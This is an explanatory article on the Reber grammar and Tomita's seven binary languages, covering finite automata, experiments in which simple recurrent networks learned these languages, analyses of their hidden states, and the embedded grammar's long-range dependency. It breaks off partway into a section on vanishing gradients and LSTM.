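# The Reber grammar and the Tomita languages as tests of what recurrent networks learn

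## What are the Reber grammar and the Tomita languages?

The Reber grammar and the Tomita languages are small artificial languages that researchers use to find out what neural networks learn from sequences. The Reber grammar is a diagram for producing strings of the letters P, S, T, V and X. It is named after the psychologist Arthur Reber, who used such diagrams from the 1960s onwards to study how people learn patterns they cannot describe. The Tomita languages are seven sets of strings of 0s and 1s. The computer scientist Masaru Tomita chose them in 1982 to test a program that inferred rules from examples.

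Around 1990 several research groups began training recurrent neural networks on these languages. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next, so earlier symbols can affect how it treats later ones. Nobody can write down the complete rule behind ordinary text or speech, but the rule behind a Reber or Tomita string fits in a table of a few lines, so an experimenter can compare the trained network with it.

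### Strings, languages and automata

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, such as {0, 1}. A string is a finite sequence of symbols from the alphabet. Its length is the number of symbols in it, and the empty string has length zero. A language, in the technical sense, is a set of strings. It may be infinite, and its strings need not mean anything. Odd parity, for instance, is the language of all binary strings with an odd number of 1s. It includes 1, 001 and 10110 but not 0, 11 or 0101.

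A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is a machine that decides whether a string belongs to a language. It has a finite set of states, including one start state and some accepting states, and a transition function, a table that gives the next state for every combination of current state and input symbol. It is deterministic because each combination leads to exactly one next state. As Bongard and Lipson (2005) describe in *Active Coevolutionary Learning of Deterministic Finite Automata*, the machine begins in the start state and reads the string one symbol at a time, moving each time to the state given in the table. If it is in an accepting state after the last symbol, the string belongs to the language.

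The automaton for odd parity needs two states.

| State | On 0, go to | On 1, go to | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | Even | Odd | No |
| Odd | Odd | Even | Yes |

On the string 10110, the machine moves from Even to Odd, stays there on the 0, returns to Even on the second 1, moves to Odd on the third, and stays there on the last 0, so it accepts the string. Two states are enough for a string of any length because the machine only tracks whether the number of 1s so far is odd.

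A regular language is one that some finite automaton recognises. Many languages are not regular. A standard example is the set of strings made of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. To recognise this language, a machine would have to remember how many 0s it had read, and because that number has no upper limit, no finite number of states is enough.

Different automata can recognise the same regular language, since a machine can have redundant states that don't affect which strings it accepts. But each regular language has exactly one minimal automaton, the one with the fewest states, if one ignores what the states are called. Two strings can share a state if, whatever continuation is added to both, the resulting strings are either both accepted or both rejected. In the parity machine, 11 and 0000 can share a state for this reason, but 1 and 11 can't, because one is already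 in the language and the other is not. The minimal automaton has one state for each group of strings that can share one.

Some languages also need a trap state, a rejecting state that the automaton cannot leave, whatever input follows. In the language of strings that contain only 1s, a single 0 sends the automaton to the trap state because no later symbols can make the string acceptable. Odd parity has no trap state, since adding a 1 to a rejected string always produces an accepted one. Some published state counts leave out the trap state, but the counts given here include it.

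### Reber's grammar

Reber's diagram has six numbered points, or nodes, and ten arrows between them, each labeled with a letter. To produce a string, one starts at node 0, follows either arrow leaving it, writes down that arrow's letter, and repeats this from each new node until reaching node 5, where the string ends.

| Node | One way out | The other way out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | T, to node 1 | P, to node 2 |
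| 1 | S, back to node 1 | X, to node 3 |
| 2 | T, back to node 2 | V, to node 4 |
| 3 | X, to node 2 | S, to node 5 |
| 4 | P, to node 3 | V, to node 5 |
| 5 | the string ends | |

Papers on recurrent networks cite different sources for the diagram. In *Graded State Machines*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991) credit it to Reber's 1976 paper, while other network papers cite his 1967 article. Reber's first experiments may therefore not have used this diagram.

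Servan-Schreiber and colleagues give the string TSXXTVPS as one example. The T leads from node 0 to node 1, and the S loops back to node 1. The first X leads to node 3 and the second to node 2. The next T loops at node 2, the V leads to node 4, the P to node 3, and the final S to node 5. The shortest strings, TXS and PVV, have three letters. Strings have no maximum length, because a path can repeat the loops at nodes 1 and 2, or the circuit from node 2 through nodes 4 and 3 and back, any number of times.

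A string can break the Reber grammar by containing an illegal letter or by ending too early. *Reber Grammar*, a page of teaching notes on a Willamette University site, gives an example of each. The last letter of TXXVVS is illegal because the second V leads to node 5, and no arrow leaves node 5. Every letter of TSSS is legal, but the string stops at node 1, where a string may not end.

The diagram generates strings. To accept or reject strings, an automaton needs a next state for every combination of node and letter. The arrows cover only ten of the thirty combinations, so the other twenty lead to a trap state. With node 5 as the only accepting state, the automaton has seven states, and no two of them can be merged. Nodes 1 and 3 both allow S and X, but they must stay separate because an S completes the string only from node 3.

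Each of the five letters appears on two arrows that lead to different nodes, so the grammar is more than a list of permitted letter pairs. An X from node 1 leads to node 3, where X or S must follow. An X from node 3 leads to node 2, where T or V must follow. A system that sees only the current X therefore has to allow all four letters. To narrow them down, it needs some memory of what came before, as the Willamette notes point out (though their rule for what may follow a T overlooks strings such as TXXTVV, in which an X comes before the second T). This memory can be short, because the current letter and the one before it always determine the node if a marker shows where the string begins.

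### Tomita's seven languages

Tomita's alphabet has only two symbols, and his rules are of quite different kinds. In the table, a star means that the symbol or group before it may occur zero or more times. The last column shows how many of the 2,047 binary strings of ten or fewer symbols each rule accepts, as counted by Watrous and Kuhn in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*.

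| Language | Which strings it contains | States in the minimal automaton | Accepted strings up to length 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1*, only 1s | 2 | 11 |
| 2 | (10)*, repetitions of 10 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | no odd-length run of 0s anywhere after an odd-length run of 1s | 5 | 652 |
| 4 | never more than two 0s in a row | 4 | 1,103 |
| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 | 683 |
| 6 | the number of 1s minus the number of 0s is a multiple of 3 | 3 | 683 |
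| 7 | 0\*1\*0\*1\*, up to four blocks in that order | 5 | 561 |

Languages 5 and 6 have no trap state. In each of the other five, one of the states in the count is a trap.

Language 3 excludes any string in which an odd run of 0s comes anywhere after an odd run of 1s. Tomita listed 0111001101, for example, as a string to reject. Its run of three 1s is followed directly by two 0s, which is allowed, but a single 0 comes later, after a pair of 1s. The rule is easy to misread as applying only to the 0s directly after an odd run of 1s, but that version would admit 716 strings up to length 10, not the 652 in the table.

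Language 5 has two equivalent descriptions, though they look different. Pollack (1991), in *The Induction of Dynamical Recognizers*, and Watrous and Kuhn divide the string into pairs of symbols and require the total number of 01 and 10 pairs to be even. Other accounts, like the table, require an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. To see why these agree, divide a string of even length into non-overlapping pairs. A 00 pair adds two 0s and a 11 pair adds two 1s, so neither changes whether a count is odd or even. A mixed pair adds one of each symbol and changes both. The number of 0s is therefore even exactly when the number of mixed pairs is even, and the same holds for the 1s. Both descriptions exclude strings of odd length, which cannot be divided into pairs and cannot contain even numbers of both symbols. The automaton's four states record whether each of the two counts is odd or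 even.

In *Dynamic Construction of Finite Automata from Examples Using Hill-Climbing* (1982), Tomita tried to build an automaton that accepts every string on a list of positive examples and none on a list of negative ones. He used hill-climbing, a search that keeps a change only if it improves a score, and no neural network. According to Pollack, the program began with a random automaton and changed it at random by adding, deleting or moving a transition, or by switching a state between accepting and rejecting. In the first stage, the score was the number of positive examples accepted minus the number of negative examples accepted. In the second stage, the program kept all the examples correct and tried to reduce the number of states, then the number of transitions.

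Pollack describes the machines as nine-state automata, while Watrous and Kuhn say they had up to eight states. The difference is probably the trap state, which, according to Pollack, Tomita built in and did not let the program alter. The first stage took from 98 mutations for language 1 to 2,052 for language 3. Tomita also found the minimal automaton for each language by brute-force enumeration and confirmed that the hill-climber had reached it.

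Finding some automaton that fits a finite list of examples is easy, as Pollack remarks, because infinitely many regular languages fit any such list. An automaton that just memorises the positive strings will do. Finding the smallest automaton that fits is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would yield fast methods for a wide range of other hard problems. Tomita picked his examples by hand to suit the seven languages he had in mind, and he published the lists. These seven short training sets are therefore not random samples of the languages. Pollack used Tomita's lists because researchers who make up their own data can keep adjusting it until the results look good.

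### The simple recurrent network

Jeffrey Elman's simple recurrent network (SRN), which he described in 1990, is the network that Servan-Schreiber and colleagues trained on Reber's grammar. It has a layer of input units, a layer of hidden units and a layer of output units. At every step a copy of the previous hidden activations goes back into the hidden layer along with the new symbol. If xₜ is the input at step t, hₜ the hidden state and yₜ the output, the network computes

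hₜ = σ(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

yₜ = σ(V hₜ + c)

W, U and V are tables of adjustable numbers called weights. W connects the input to the hidden layer, U connects the old hidden state to the new one, and V connects the hidden layer to the output. The constants b and c shift each unit's total up or down. The function σ(v) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ) squeezes any number to between 0 and 1. Other researchers, including Pollack, Watrous and Kuhn, used second-order networks, in which each weight multiplies the product of a hidden unit's value and an input unit's value.

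Servan-Schreiber and colleagues coded the input numerically by giving each letter its own unit, set to 1 when that letter was present and 0 otherwise, a scheme now known as one-hot coding. There were five units for the letters and two for the beginning and end of the string, so each xₜ was a list of seven numbers with a single 1 in it. This code makes no letters more alike than others, so the network has to learn which ones to treat as similar from the order in which they occur. Their first network had only three hidden units, and they set the copied activations to zero before each string.

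The three hidden activations can be any numbers between 0 and 1, and two different routes to the same node of Reber's diagram may produce slightly different values. If the hidden state took only six distinct values, one for each node, the equation for hₜ would be a transition function like that of an automaton.

Training starts from random weights. The network processes an example, and the error E measures how far its output is from the target, typically as the sum of the squared differences. Gradient descent then changes each weight w a little in the direction that reduces E, replacing w with w − η ∂E/∂w, where the learning rate η is a small positive number. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute the derivatives ∂E/∂w, applies the chain rule backwards from the output through the layers.

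In a recurrent network this raises a difficulty, because a weight affects the output along two routes. It acts on the current step directly, and it also helped to produce the hidden state that arrived from the step before. For any weight w that feeds the hidden layer,

dhₜ/dw = (direct effect at step t) + (∂hₜ/∂hₜ₋₁) · (dhₜ₋₁/dw)

The last factor contains the same kind of sum for step t−1, and so on back to the first symbol. Full backpropagation through time keeps all these terms, treating the network as one deep network with a layer for every symbol. Truncated backpropagation through time stops after a fixed number of steps. In the extreme case, Elman's procedure drops the second term and treats the copied hidden state as another input.

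Truncation saves computation, and the network can still use its past because the hidden state carries information forward. But no error signal trains the weights to store something now because it will matter five symbols later. For example, S and X are the legal letters at both node 1 and node 3 of Reber's diagram, so the error on the next letter gives no reason to keep the two nodes apart. The error one letter later does, but Elman's gradient does not carry it back. In this case, the inputs alone happen to make the hidden states different, because T or S leads into node 1 and X or P into node 3.

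Researchers disagreed about how much it matters to compute the complete gradient. Pollack unrolled the recurrent loop by a single step and wrote that complete unrolling had met with only modest success. Watrous and Kuhn computed the complete gradient and considered it a key element in their results.

### Predicting the next symbol and judging the whole string

Experiments with these languages use one of two tasks. In next-symbol prediction, the network reads a valid string and tries to predict each symbol before it arrives. In string classification, it reads a whole string, valid or not, and then has to decide whether the string belongs to the language. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues used prediction for the Reber grammar, while Watrous and Kuhn, as well as Pollack, used classification for the Tomita languages.

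Prediction needs no negative examples and gives the network far more feedback than classification. A string of n letters provides n + 1 targets, counting the first letter and the end marker, whereas classification provides a single yes or no after the last symbol. Perfect prediction is impossible, however, because two letters can follow at every node before the last. Suppose a letter comes next with probability p and its output unit has activation a. The expected squared error is p(1 − a)² + (1 − p)a², which is smallest when a = p. If the strings take each branch half the time, the best possible network therefore gives both legal letters an activation of 0.5 and the others 0. To classify whole strings, Servan-Schreiber and colleagues checked each letter against the network's prediction and rejected the string at the first letter whose activation was 0.3 or lower.

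That procedure rejects a string as soon as one letter fails the check, whatever follows. The experimenter has therefore supplied the automaton's trap state, and the network never has to learn it. Pollack's networks had to learn their trap states, and he noted that they generally failed to do so. This difference alone makes results from the two tasks hard to compare.

Prediction also does not suit every language. In Tomita's languages 5 and 6, any string can be extended to a valid one, so both 0 and 1 are legal at every point. A network could learn which digits may follow without learning anything about the rule, because only the legality of the end marker depends on the state. In Reber's grammar, the legal letters change from node to node, so a network's predictions reveal much of what it has stored.

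Whichever task the experimenter chooses, knowing the rule makes it possible to label any number of new strings, including strings much longer than those used in training. Testing on longer strings can reveal that a network has not learned the rule, even if it handles short strings correctly. At one stage of training, Pollack's network for odd parity separated all its training strings, none longer than five symbols. But when he gave it longer and longer runs of 1s, the output settled at about 0.6 whether the number of 1s was odd or even. A little more training fixed the problem.

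Because the rule is known, researchers can also compare a network's hidden states with the minimal automaton, which specifies which strings must lead to different states. But knowing the rule does not always explain a network's errors. One of Watrous and Kuhn's networks fitted Tomita's examples for language 3 almost perfectly, then misclassified more than a fifth of the test strings. One explanation they offered was that the examples had not fully specified the language.

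## Can a simple recurrent network learn Reber's grammar, and what do its hidden units store?

In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (1988), Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland reported that a simple recurrent network with three hidden units can learn to predict Reber strings without error. They then examined its hidden activations to see whether these matched the nodes of Reber's diagram. They described the work again in several longer versions up to 1991.

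### Training and tests

The experimenters generated 60,000 training strings of 3 to 30 letters, taking either arrow at each node with equal probability. The network's weights started as random numbers between −0.5 and +0.5 and changed after every letter.

They set the threshold for a predicted letter at 0.3, well below the ideal activation of 0.5, because they had trained with momentum. Momentum adds part of the previous weight change to each new one, and it sometimes left the activations of legal letters as low as 0.3.

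In the first test, a program picked symbols at random from the five letters and the end marker, and stopped when it picked one that the network had not predicted. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues ran 130,000 such strings for the 1991 version. Of these, 260 were grammatical, and the network accepted exactly those. It also accepted all of 20,000 strings that the grammar had generated. The researchers then made some strings of more than 100 letters by repeating the grammar's loops. At every step, the network predicted both legal letters and no others.

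The published accounts differ in some details. In *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989) report using 70,000 random strings, 0.3% of them grammatical, and resetting the copied activations to 0.5 before each string. The 1991 paper gives the reset value as 0. In *Encoding Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1989) describe training on 200,000 strings, but add that one run needed only 60,000. The three researchers probably ran the experiment more than once, and they report perfect scores every time.

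The 1989 technical report also prints the activations of a three-unit network as it reads the start symbol B and the first letters of TXXVV.

| Symbol just read | Node reached | Hidden activations | Main outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0.01, 0.00, 0.10 | T 0.53, P 0.38 |
| T | 1 | 0.84, 0.00, 0.28 | X 0.56, S 0.39 |
| X | 3 | 0.74, 0.00, 0.93 | S 0.44, X 0.37 |
| X | 2 | 0.06, 0.09, 0.99 | V 0.55, T 0.50 |

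The last two rows have the same input but no predictions in common. Only the hidden activations copied from the previous step can explain the difference.

The first two tests are easier than their size suggests. Only T and P can begin a string, so two thirds of the random strings fail at the first symbol and eight ninths fail by the second. Only about 20 of the 130,000 would have reached an eighth symbol. The network had also already seen most of the 20,000 grammatical strings in training. The 43 legal strings of three to eight letters make up 82% of what the generator produces, and each would appear more than 200 times, on average, in 60,000 training strings.

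The very long strings are better evidence of generalisation, because they cannot have appeared in training. But repeating a loop adds little difficulty once the network's activations have settled to a fixed pattern, since the fiftieth S in a row is then no harder to process than the fifth. When Servan-Schreiber and colleagues fed the same letter repeatedly to untrained networks with three hidden units, the activations settled after about three repetitions.

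It is also unclear how often training succeeds. Fahlman notes in *The Recurrent Cascade-Correlation Architecture* that the 60,000 strings, and the 20,000 needed by a network with fifteen hidden units, were best results, not averages. He trained a different kind of network, which adds hidden units one at a time and connects each one back only to itself, on 128 strings repeated about 195 times. The network needed two hidden units in nine of ten runs and three in the tenth. All ten networks made perfect predictions on 128 new strings, though by a different criterion, which required the two legal letters to have the two highest outputs.

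### A table of letter pairs predicts perfectly

The last two symbols always determine the node, so a short table is enough to predict Reber strings. B marks the start of the string.

| Node | Last two symbols | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | B alone | T, P |
| 1 | BT, TS, SS | S, X |
| 2 | BP, PT, TT, XT, XX, PX | T, V |
| 3 | TX, SX, VP | S, X |
| 4 | PV, TV, XV | P, V |
| 5 | XS, PS, VV | end of string |

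No pair appears in two rows, so a lookup table with these 18 pairs, plus an entry for the start, predicts as well as any system can. It would pass all three tests, including the one with strings of more than 100 letters, using only the current letter and the one before it.

A recurrent network can store even less. To determine the new node from the current letter, it only needs to have stored which of three groups the previous node was in: nodes 0 and 1, nodes 2 and 3, or node 4. No two nodes in the same group have an outgoing arrow with the same letter, so the group and the letter together identify a single arrow. Two groups would be too few, because nodes 0, 2 and 4 must all be in different groups. Arrows labelled T leave nodes 0 and 2, arrows labelled P leave nodes 0 and 4, and arrows labelled V leave nodes 2 and 4.

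The perfect scores therefore show that the network learned to combine the current letter with a little information about what came just before, and that it could do this reliably throughout each string. They don't show that it can remember anything over a longer stretch. They also don't show that it stores nodes, because a network that stored only the last two letters would make the same predictions.

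The copied hidden state needs to contain only a trace of the previous letter, which helps explain why Elman's shortened training procedure works here. Fahlman reports that A. W. Smith and David Zipser needed between 19,000 and 63,000 strings for the same task with real-time recurrent learning, which computes the complete gradient. The Elman networks needed about as many, although the two architectures also differed in other ways.

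### Cluster analysis of the hidden units

The experimenters could not tell from the test scores what the network stored, so they used cluster analysis, which groups patterns by similarity. They ran a small random set of grammatical strings through the trained network and recorded the hidden activations after every letter. With three hidden units, each pattern is a point in three-dimensional space. They calculated the Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) between every pair of points. In the activation table above, for example, the patterns for T and the first X are 0.66 apart, and those for the two Xs are 0.69 apart.

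A program builds a tree from these distances. Typically, it joins the two closest patterns into a group, then keeps joining the next closest patterns or groups until all are connected. Patterns that join early are similar, and large groups that join only near the end are far apart.

In the three-unit network, the main groups of hidden-unit patterns matched the nodes of the grammar. One group contained all the patterns for node 5, whether the last letter was V or S, so the network had grouped different letters that called for the same prediction. Within each group, the patterns still differed according to the route taken through the grammar. Strings that ended in VV, PS and SXS formed separate subgroups at node 5, and the patterns after BT, BTS and BTSS were close but not identical. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues concluded that the network approximates the automaton.

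They also pointed out that such a close match is the exception. In a network with fifteen hidden units, only nodes 4 and 5 had a single group of patterns each. The patterns for nodes 1, 2 and 3 split into groups according to the arrow that had led to the node. (Node 4 could not have split this way, since only one arrow leads to it.) This network predicted just as well. In terms of automata theory, it behaved like a machine with redundant states.

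With few hidden units, a network tends to form one pattern per node, but it can also give different nodes almost the same pattern. Some three-unit networks did this for nodes 1 and 3, which allow the same letters, and then could not distinguish the first X in a string from the second.

*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) suggests why redundant states survive training. According to the paper's theory, two hidden states merge during learning only if their input histories are long enough and require the same outputs after every continuation in the training data. States with shorter histories can stay separate even though nothing in the task distinguishes them. In the paper's experiments on parity, 103,460 pairs of states merged, and the two states in every pair agreed on all future outputs. The networks and task were different from those of 1988, but the theory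 fits the fifteen-unit result.

### Do the clusters come from training?

Kolen (1994) argued in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space* that such clusters are not evidence of learning. He ran every Reber string of up to eight letters through an untrained network with two hidden units and random weights. The network's states clustered by the last two letters. Because those letters determine the node of the grammar, one could label each small cluster with a node.

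The explanation lies in how a network with small weights updates its hidden state. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, consider a network in which every input symbol shrinks the distance between any two hidden states by at least a factor C, where C is less than 1. Suppose two different histories end in the same r symbols. Each shared symbol shrinks the distance between their hidden states h and h′ again, so after all r symbols

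|h − h′| ≤ Cʳ √N

where N is the number of hidden units and √N is the greatest distance possible at the outset. For a network with three hidden units and starting weights no larger than 0.5, C is at most 0.375. (The sigmoid function's slope never exceeds 1/4, and nine such weights can stretch a distance by no more than 1.5.) Two histories with the same last two letters then end up at most 0.24 apart, and with the same last four letters at most 0.03 apart. Histories with recent letters in common therefore cluster before any training. Tiňo and colleagues recommend comparing every trained network with an untrained one and with Markov models, which predict from the last few symbols alone. For Reber's grammar, the table of letter pairs is such a model, and no network can beat it.

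Kolen's argument does not explain everything that the 1988 experiments found. His random network grouped its states first by the latest letter, so a T that led to node 1 was close to a T that led to node 2. The trained three-unit network grouped them by node, whatever the letter. The 1988 researchers also examined a network before training, using a reduced grammar with twelve strings, and they too found groups based on letters. After 700 passes through those strings, training had rearranged the clusters so that the pattern for the final S joined the pattern for the final V, which also predicts the end of the string. Kolen accepted that the prediction task requires an arrangement that the single output layer can use.

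The objection is stronger against the fifteen-unit network. In that network, patterns for the same node stayed separate if they came from different arrows, much as one would expect without training.

In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden-State Vectors and Semantic Structures*, Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test of whether hidden states cluster by automaton state, using 1,950 trained networks that included Elman networks and newer designs. On 59 regular languages, clusters usually corresponded to states of the minimal automaton, especially when the network was well trained. The match was much poorer for languages that no finite automaton can recognise. Their measure penalises a cluster that mixes several automaton states but not a state that is spread over several clusters, so redundant states like those of the fifteen-unit network would count as a success.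 Researchers have since begun to look for similar structure in language models, as in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026).

### A limit on length

If hidden states retain traces of the route, a network might be able to use them when the task requires it. To test this, the experimenters limited strings to eight letters, so that the letters that can come next depend on the route. After TSSXXV, which has six letters, the string can end with V or with PS. After TSSSXXV, which leads to the same node, only V is possible, because PS would bring the total to nine letters. The two cases differ by a single S, five steps before the network must predict the next letter.

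The limit also complicates the language, since a recogniser must track the length as well as the node. The minimal automaton for the 43 strings of three to eight letters has 25 states, compared with seven for the grammar without the limit.

A network with fifteen hidden units learned the distinction after training on 21 of the 43 strings for 2,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. After TSSXXV its outputs were 0.54 for P and 0.48 for V, and after TSSSXXV they were 0.02 for P and 0.97 for V. A table of letter pairs could not produce this difference, because both strings end in XV.

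But this contrast does not show generalisation. The training strings listed in the 1989 technical report include TSSXXVV, TSSXXVPS and TSSSXXVV, so the network might have memorised all three endings. The other 22 strings, which were not used in training, provide a better test. They required 165 predictions, of which the network got 145 (88%) right. In ten cases, it gave an activation above 0.05 to a letter that could not come next, and in ten others it missed one of two possible continuations. Its accuracy was well below the perfect scores on the unlimited grammar, but the task was harder, the training set was tiny, and the threshold for a wrong letter was much stricter.

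### How the network comes to use more context

The network ignores earlier letters at first and learns to use them during training. After 100 epochs on the reduced grammar, its outputs after the first S of a string were 0.36 for S, 0.33 for X and 0.17 for the end marker. Its outputs after the final S were almost the same, although only the end marker is correct there. A proposed explanation is that the hidden patterns keep changing early in training, so the changes to the weights that read the copied patterns cancel out. The link between each letter and its possible successors is stable from the start, and the network learns it first.

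Once each letter produces a steady hidden pattern, the copy of that pattern identifies the previous letter. The new hidden state can then combine two letters, the next can combine three, and so on. The network can thus learn to use distant letters despite Elman's truncated gradient.

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues measured this growth in another network with fifteen hidden units. They trained it on all 43 short strings for 1,000 epochs and tested it before training and after every 50 epochs. For comparison, they calculated what an ideal predictor would do with a limited memory. If it remembers the last k letters, its best output for each possible successor is the conditional probability

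P(next letter | last k letters)

They estimated these probabilities for every k from 0 to 6. At k = 0, the probabilities are the overall letter frequencies. For each k, they averaged the probabilities over all the routes to a node, which left one value for each of the grammar's ten arrows and one for the end of the string. They then used regression to measure how much of the variation in the network's average outputs each set of eleven values explained.

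Before training, the letter frequencies gave the best fit. At epochs 50 and 100, the probabilities based on one letter fit best, followed later by those based on two, three, four and finally five letters. The fit for six letters rose steadily but caught up only much later. The different sets of probabilities are strongly correlated, and each contains only eleven values, so the regressions cannot be used to determine exactly how much context the network used at any point. The order in which the sets became the best fit is clearer, and it agrees with the explanation of how context builds up.

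### Graded state machines

The authors called this kind of network a "graded state machine". Like a finite automaton, it has no separate counter or other store. But its states are patterns of hidden-unit activity, which can be more or less alike rather than only the same or different.

With a length limit, the activations after TSSXXV and TSSSXXV differed by no more than 0.03 in nine of the fifteen hidden units, and the largest difference in any unit was 0.36. The network so represented the two strings similarly, as expected for strings that reach the same node, but the remaining differences were enough to make it stop predicting P. An automaton would need two separate states here, and its transition table would not show that they were related.

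Fifteen hidden units could also form more than a billion patterns, even if each unit took only four distinguishable values. The authors suggested that similarity between patterns would also make such a network tolerant of noise and able to recover after an unexpected symbol, where an ordinary automaton might get stuck. They reported no experiment that tested this.

However, Cleeremans and colleagues observed that the hidden state tends to lose information about the route if it does not help predict the next letter. Extra hidden units slow this loss because they leave more room for small differences that are not yet useful.

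## What happens when the last letter depends on the first?

Cleeremans and colleagues built a grammar in which the first letter of a string determines the last but does not affect the letters in between. They wanted to see how much it matters that a simple recurrent network loses information it does not need to predict the next letter. A string of this embedded Reber grammar starts with T or P, continues with a complete Reber string, and ends with the letter it started with. For example, TPVVT and PPVVP are legal, but TPVVP is not. Most later papers also put B and E around the inner string and around the whole string, so TPVVT becomes BTBPVVETE.

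A predictor that uses only the last k letters cannot always get the final letter right, however large k is. The inner string may contain k S's in a row, as in TTS…SXST and PTS…SXSP. Just before the final letter, the last k letters are the same in both strings, but the first string must end in T and the second in P.

Avcu, Shibata and Heinz (2017), in *Subregular Complexity and Deep Learning*, classify Reber's grammar as strictly local, which means that its strings can be checked by looking only at short windows of neighbouring symbols, in this case three at a time. They place the embedded grammar in a larger class, the locally testable languages, where a checker can also record which windows occur anywhere in the string. In the version with markers, for example, a string that contains both BTB and EPE breaks the rule, however far apart they are.

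Checking the last letter requires storing only whether the string began with T or P. But a finite automaton has no separate memory for this, so it needs two copies of all six nodes of Reber's diagram, one for each first letter. The minimal automaton for the version without markers also has a start state, an accepting state and a trap state, for a total of fifteen states, compared with seven for the plain grammar.

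### Why the first letter fades

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues isolated the difficulty by training networks on just two strings, which differed only in their first and last letters and had a run of S's in between. To predict the right last letter for each string, the network must be in a different hidden state after the final S of each. The input at that point is the same in both strings, so the difference has to come from the hidden state copied from the previous step. The same argument applies at every earlier S, back to the first letter.

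An untrained network's hidden states already differ somewhat depending on the first letter, but the difference fades during a long run of identical letters as the activations settle. Training can weaken it further. The correct predictions during the run are the same whichever letter came first, so the weight changes that improve them also tend to make the hidden states identical. In some cases the total error fell at first and then rose sharply, because learning the middle of the strings had erased the difference the network needed to predict the last letter.

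A network with fifteen hidden units learned the two strings, but only after about 10,000 epochs and a long period without progress. The experimenters then trained networks with 7, 15, 30 or 120 hidden units on gaps of 2, 4, 6 or 12 letters. Larger networks learned faster, especially when the gap was long, but training time grew exponentially with the length of the gap for every network size.

### The experiments of 1989 and 1991

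For the embedded grammar, the networks in both papers had fifteen hidden units, and both papers compared two ways of generating the training strings. In the equal version, the two arrows at a branching point each had a probability of 0.5, whatever the first letter. In the biased version, some of these probabilities depended on the first letter. The test strings always came from the equal version. A prediction counted only if one letter had at least 60% of the output activation.

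| Experiment | Average length of training strings | Correct | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989, equal | 7 letters | no preference for either letter | – | – |
| 1989, biased | 7 letters | 66.9% | 11.3% | 21.8% |
| 1991, equal | 6.5 letters | 75% | 6.3% | 18.7% |
| 1991, biased | 5.8 letters | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The network did much better with equal probabilities in 1991 than in 1989, but the task had become easier. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues had removed the S and T loops from the inner grammar to shorten the strings. This also removed the long runs of a single letter in which hidden states converge. They trained the network for longer too, on 900,000 strings (almost six million letters), compared with 2.4 million letters in 1989. They did not test the two changes separately.

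The 75% is also less impressive than it looks, because most of the test strings were short. Without the loops, half of all inner strings are TXS or PVV, and another eighth are PVPS. A network that could handle only these three would score 62.5%. Performance was best on inner strings of three or four letters and got worse as they got longer. In the biased experiment of 1989, it fell to chance at seven letters.

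The bias helps because remembering the first letter then reduces the network's error while it is still inside the inner string. Suppose an arrow has a probability of 0.8 after an initial T and 0.5 after an initial P. A network that has lost the first letter can do no better than an output of about 0.65, which adds 0.0225 to the expected squared error of that unit. This is much less than the 0.25 added by guessing the last letter, but it arises early, so a training procedure that goes back only one step can use it. With equal probabilities, forgetting the first letter adds no error until the end of the string.

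The 1991 comparison does not isolate this effect, because the biased training strings were also shorter. The paper's description of the bias does not fit its own figures. It gives a probability of 0.8 to the X that leaves node 3 in one branch and to the P that leaves node 4 in the other, which would produce strings of about 7.6 letters on average. If the competing arrows, which end the inner string, had the 0.8 probability instead, the average would be about 5.75 letters, close to the reported 5.8. The 1989 experiment is better evidence because its two sets of training strings had the same average length, and the bias still took the network from no preference to a score of 66.9%.

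### Do real sentences contain such hints?

Cleeremans and colleagues argued that the equal version is harder than natural language. In "The dog that chased the cat is playful", the verb "is" depends on a noun five words earlier, and with "dogs" it would be "are". The clause in between is the same in both cases, but a listener may expect different words in it depending on the number of dogs. After "chased", "itself" is possible only for one dog and "each other" only for several, and a pack of dogs probably chases different things from a single dog. Retaining the number of dogs throughout the clause would then improve a network's predictions of the words in it.

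The experiments support part of this argument. Some inner strings, such as PVPXVV, were equally likely after either first letter even in the biased training set. The network could still retain the first letter across these strings, because the strings it had learned from differed on average between the two first letters. So the hints don't have to appear in every string.

Neither paper measured how strong the hints are in real text, though. The 1991 paper calls the differences in its grammar rather small, but a change from 0.5 to 0.8 at a branching point is substantial. Hints also depend on the construction. In "the dog that the cats chase", the inner verb agrees with "cats" and gives no information about the number of dogs. The experiments therefore show that statistical hints can help a simple recurrent network succeed over short gaps where it would otherwise fail, but they don't show that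 ordinary sentences supply enough of these hints.

The biased network encoded the first letter as a slight shift in each hidden state, much as the network trained with a length limit had encoded length. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues found that the hidden states for the same inner string were more alike after T and P than the hidden states for different inner strings were after the same first letter. The network could therefore use much of the same computation for both branches.

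### Vanishing gradients and the LSTM cell

Elman's training procedure does not carry the error at the last letter back to the first, so an obvious remedy is to compute the complete gradient, as real-time recurrent learning does. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, explained why this is often not enough. To change what the network stored q steps ago, the error has to pass back through q steps, and along any one path of connections each step multiplies it by

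w · σ′(v)

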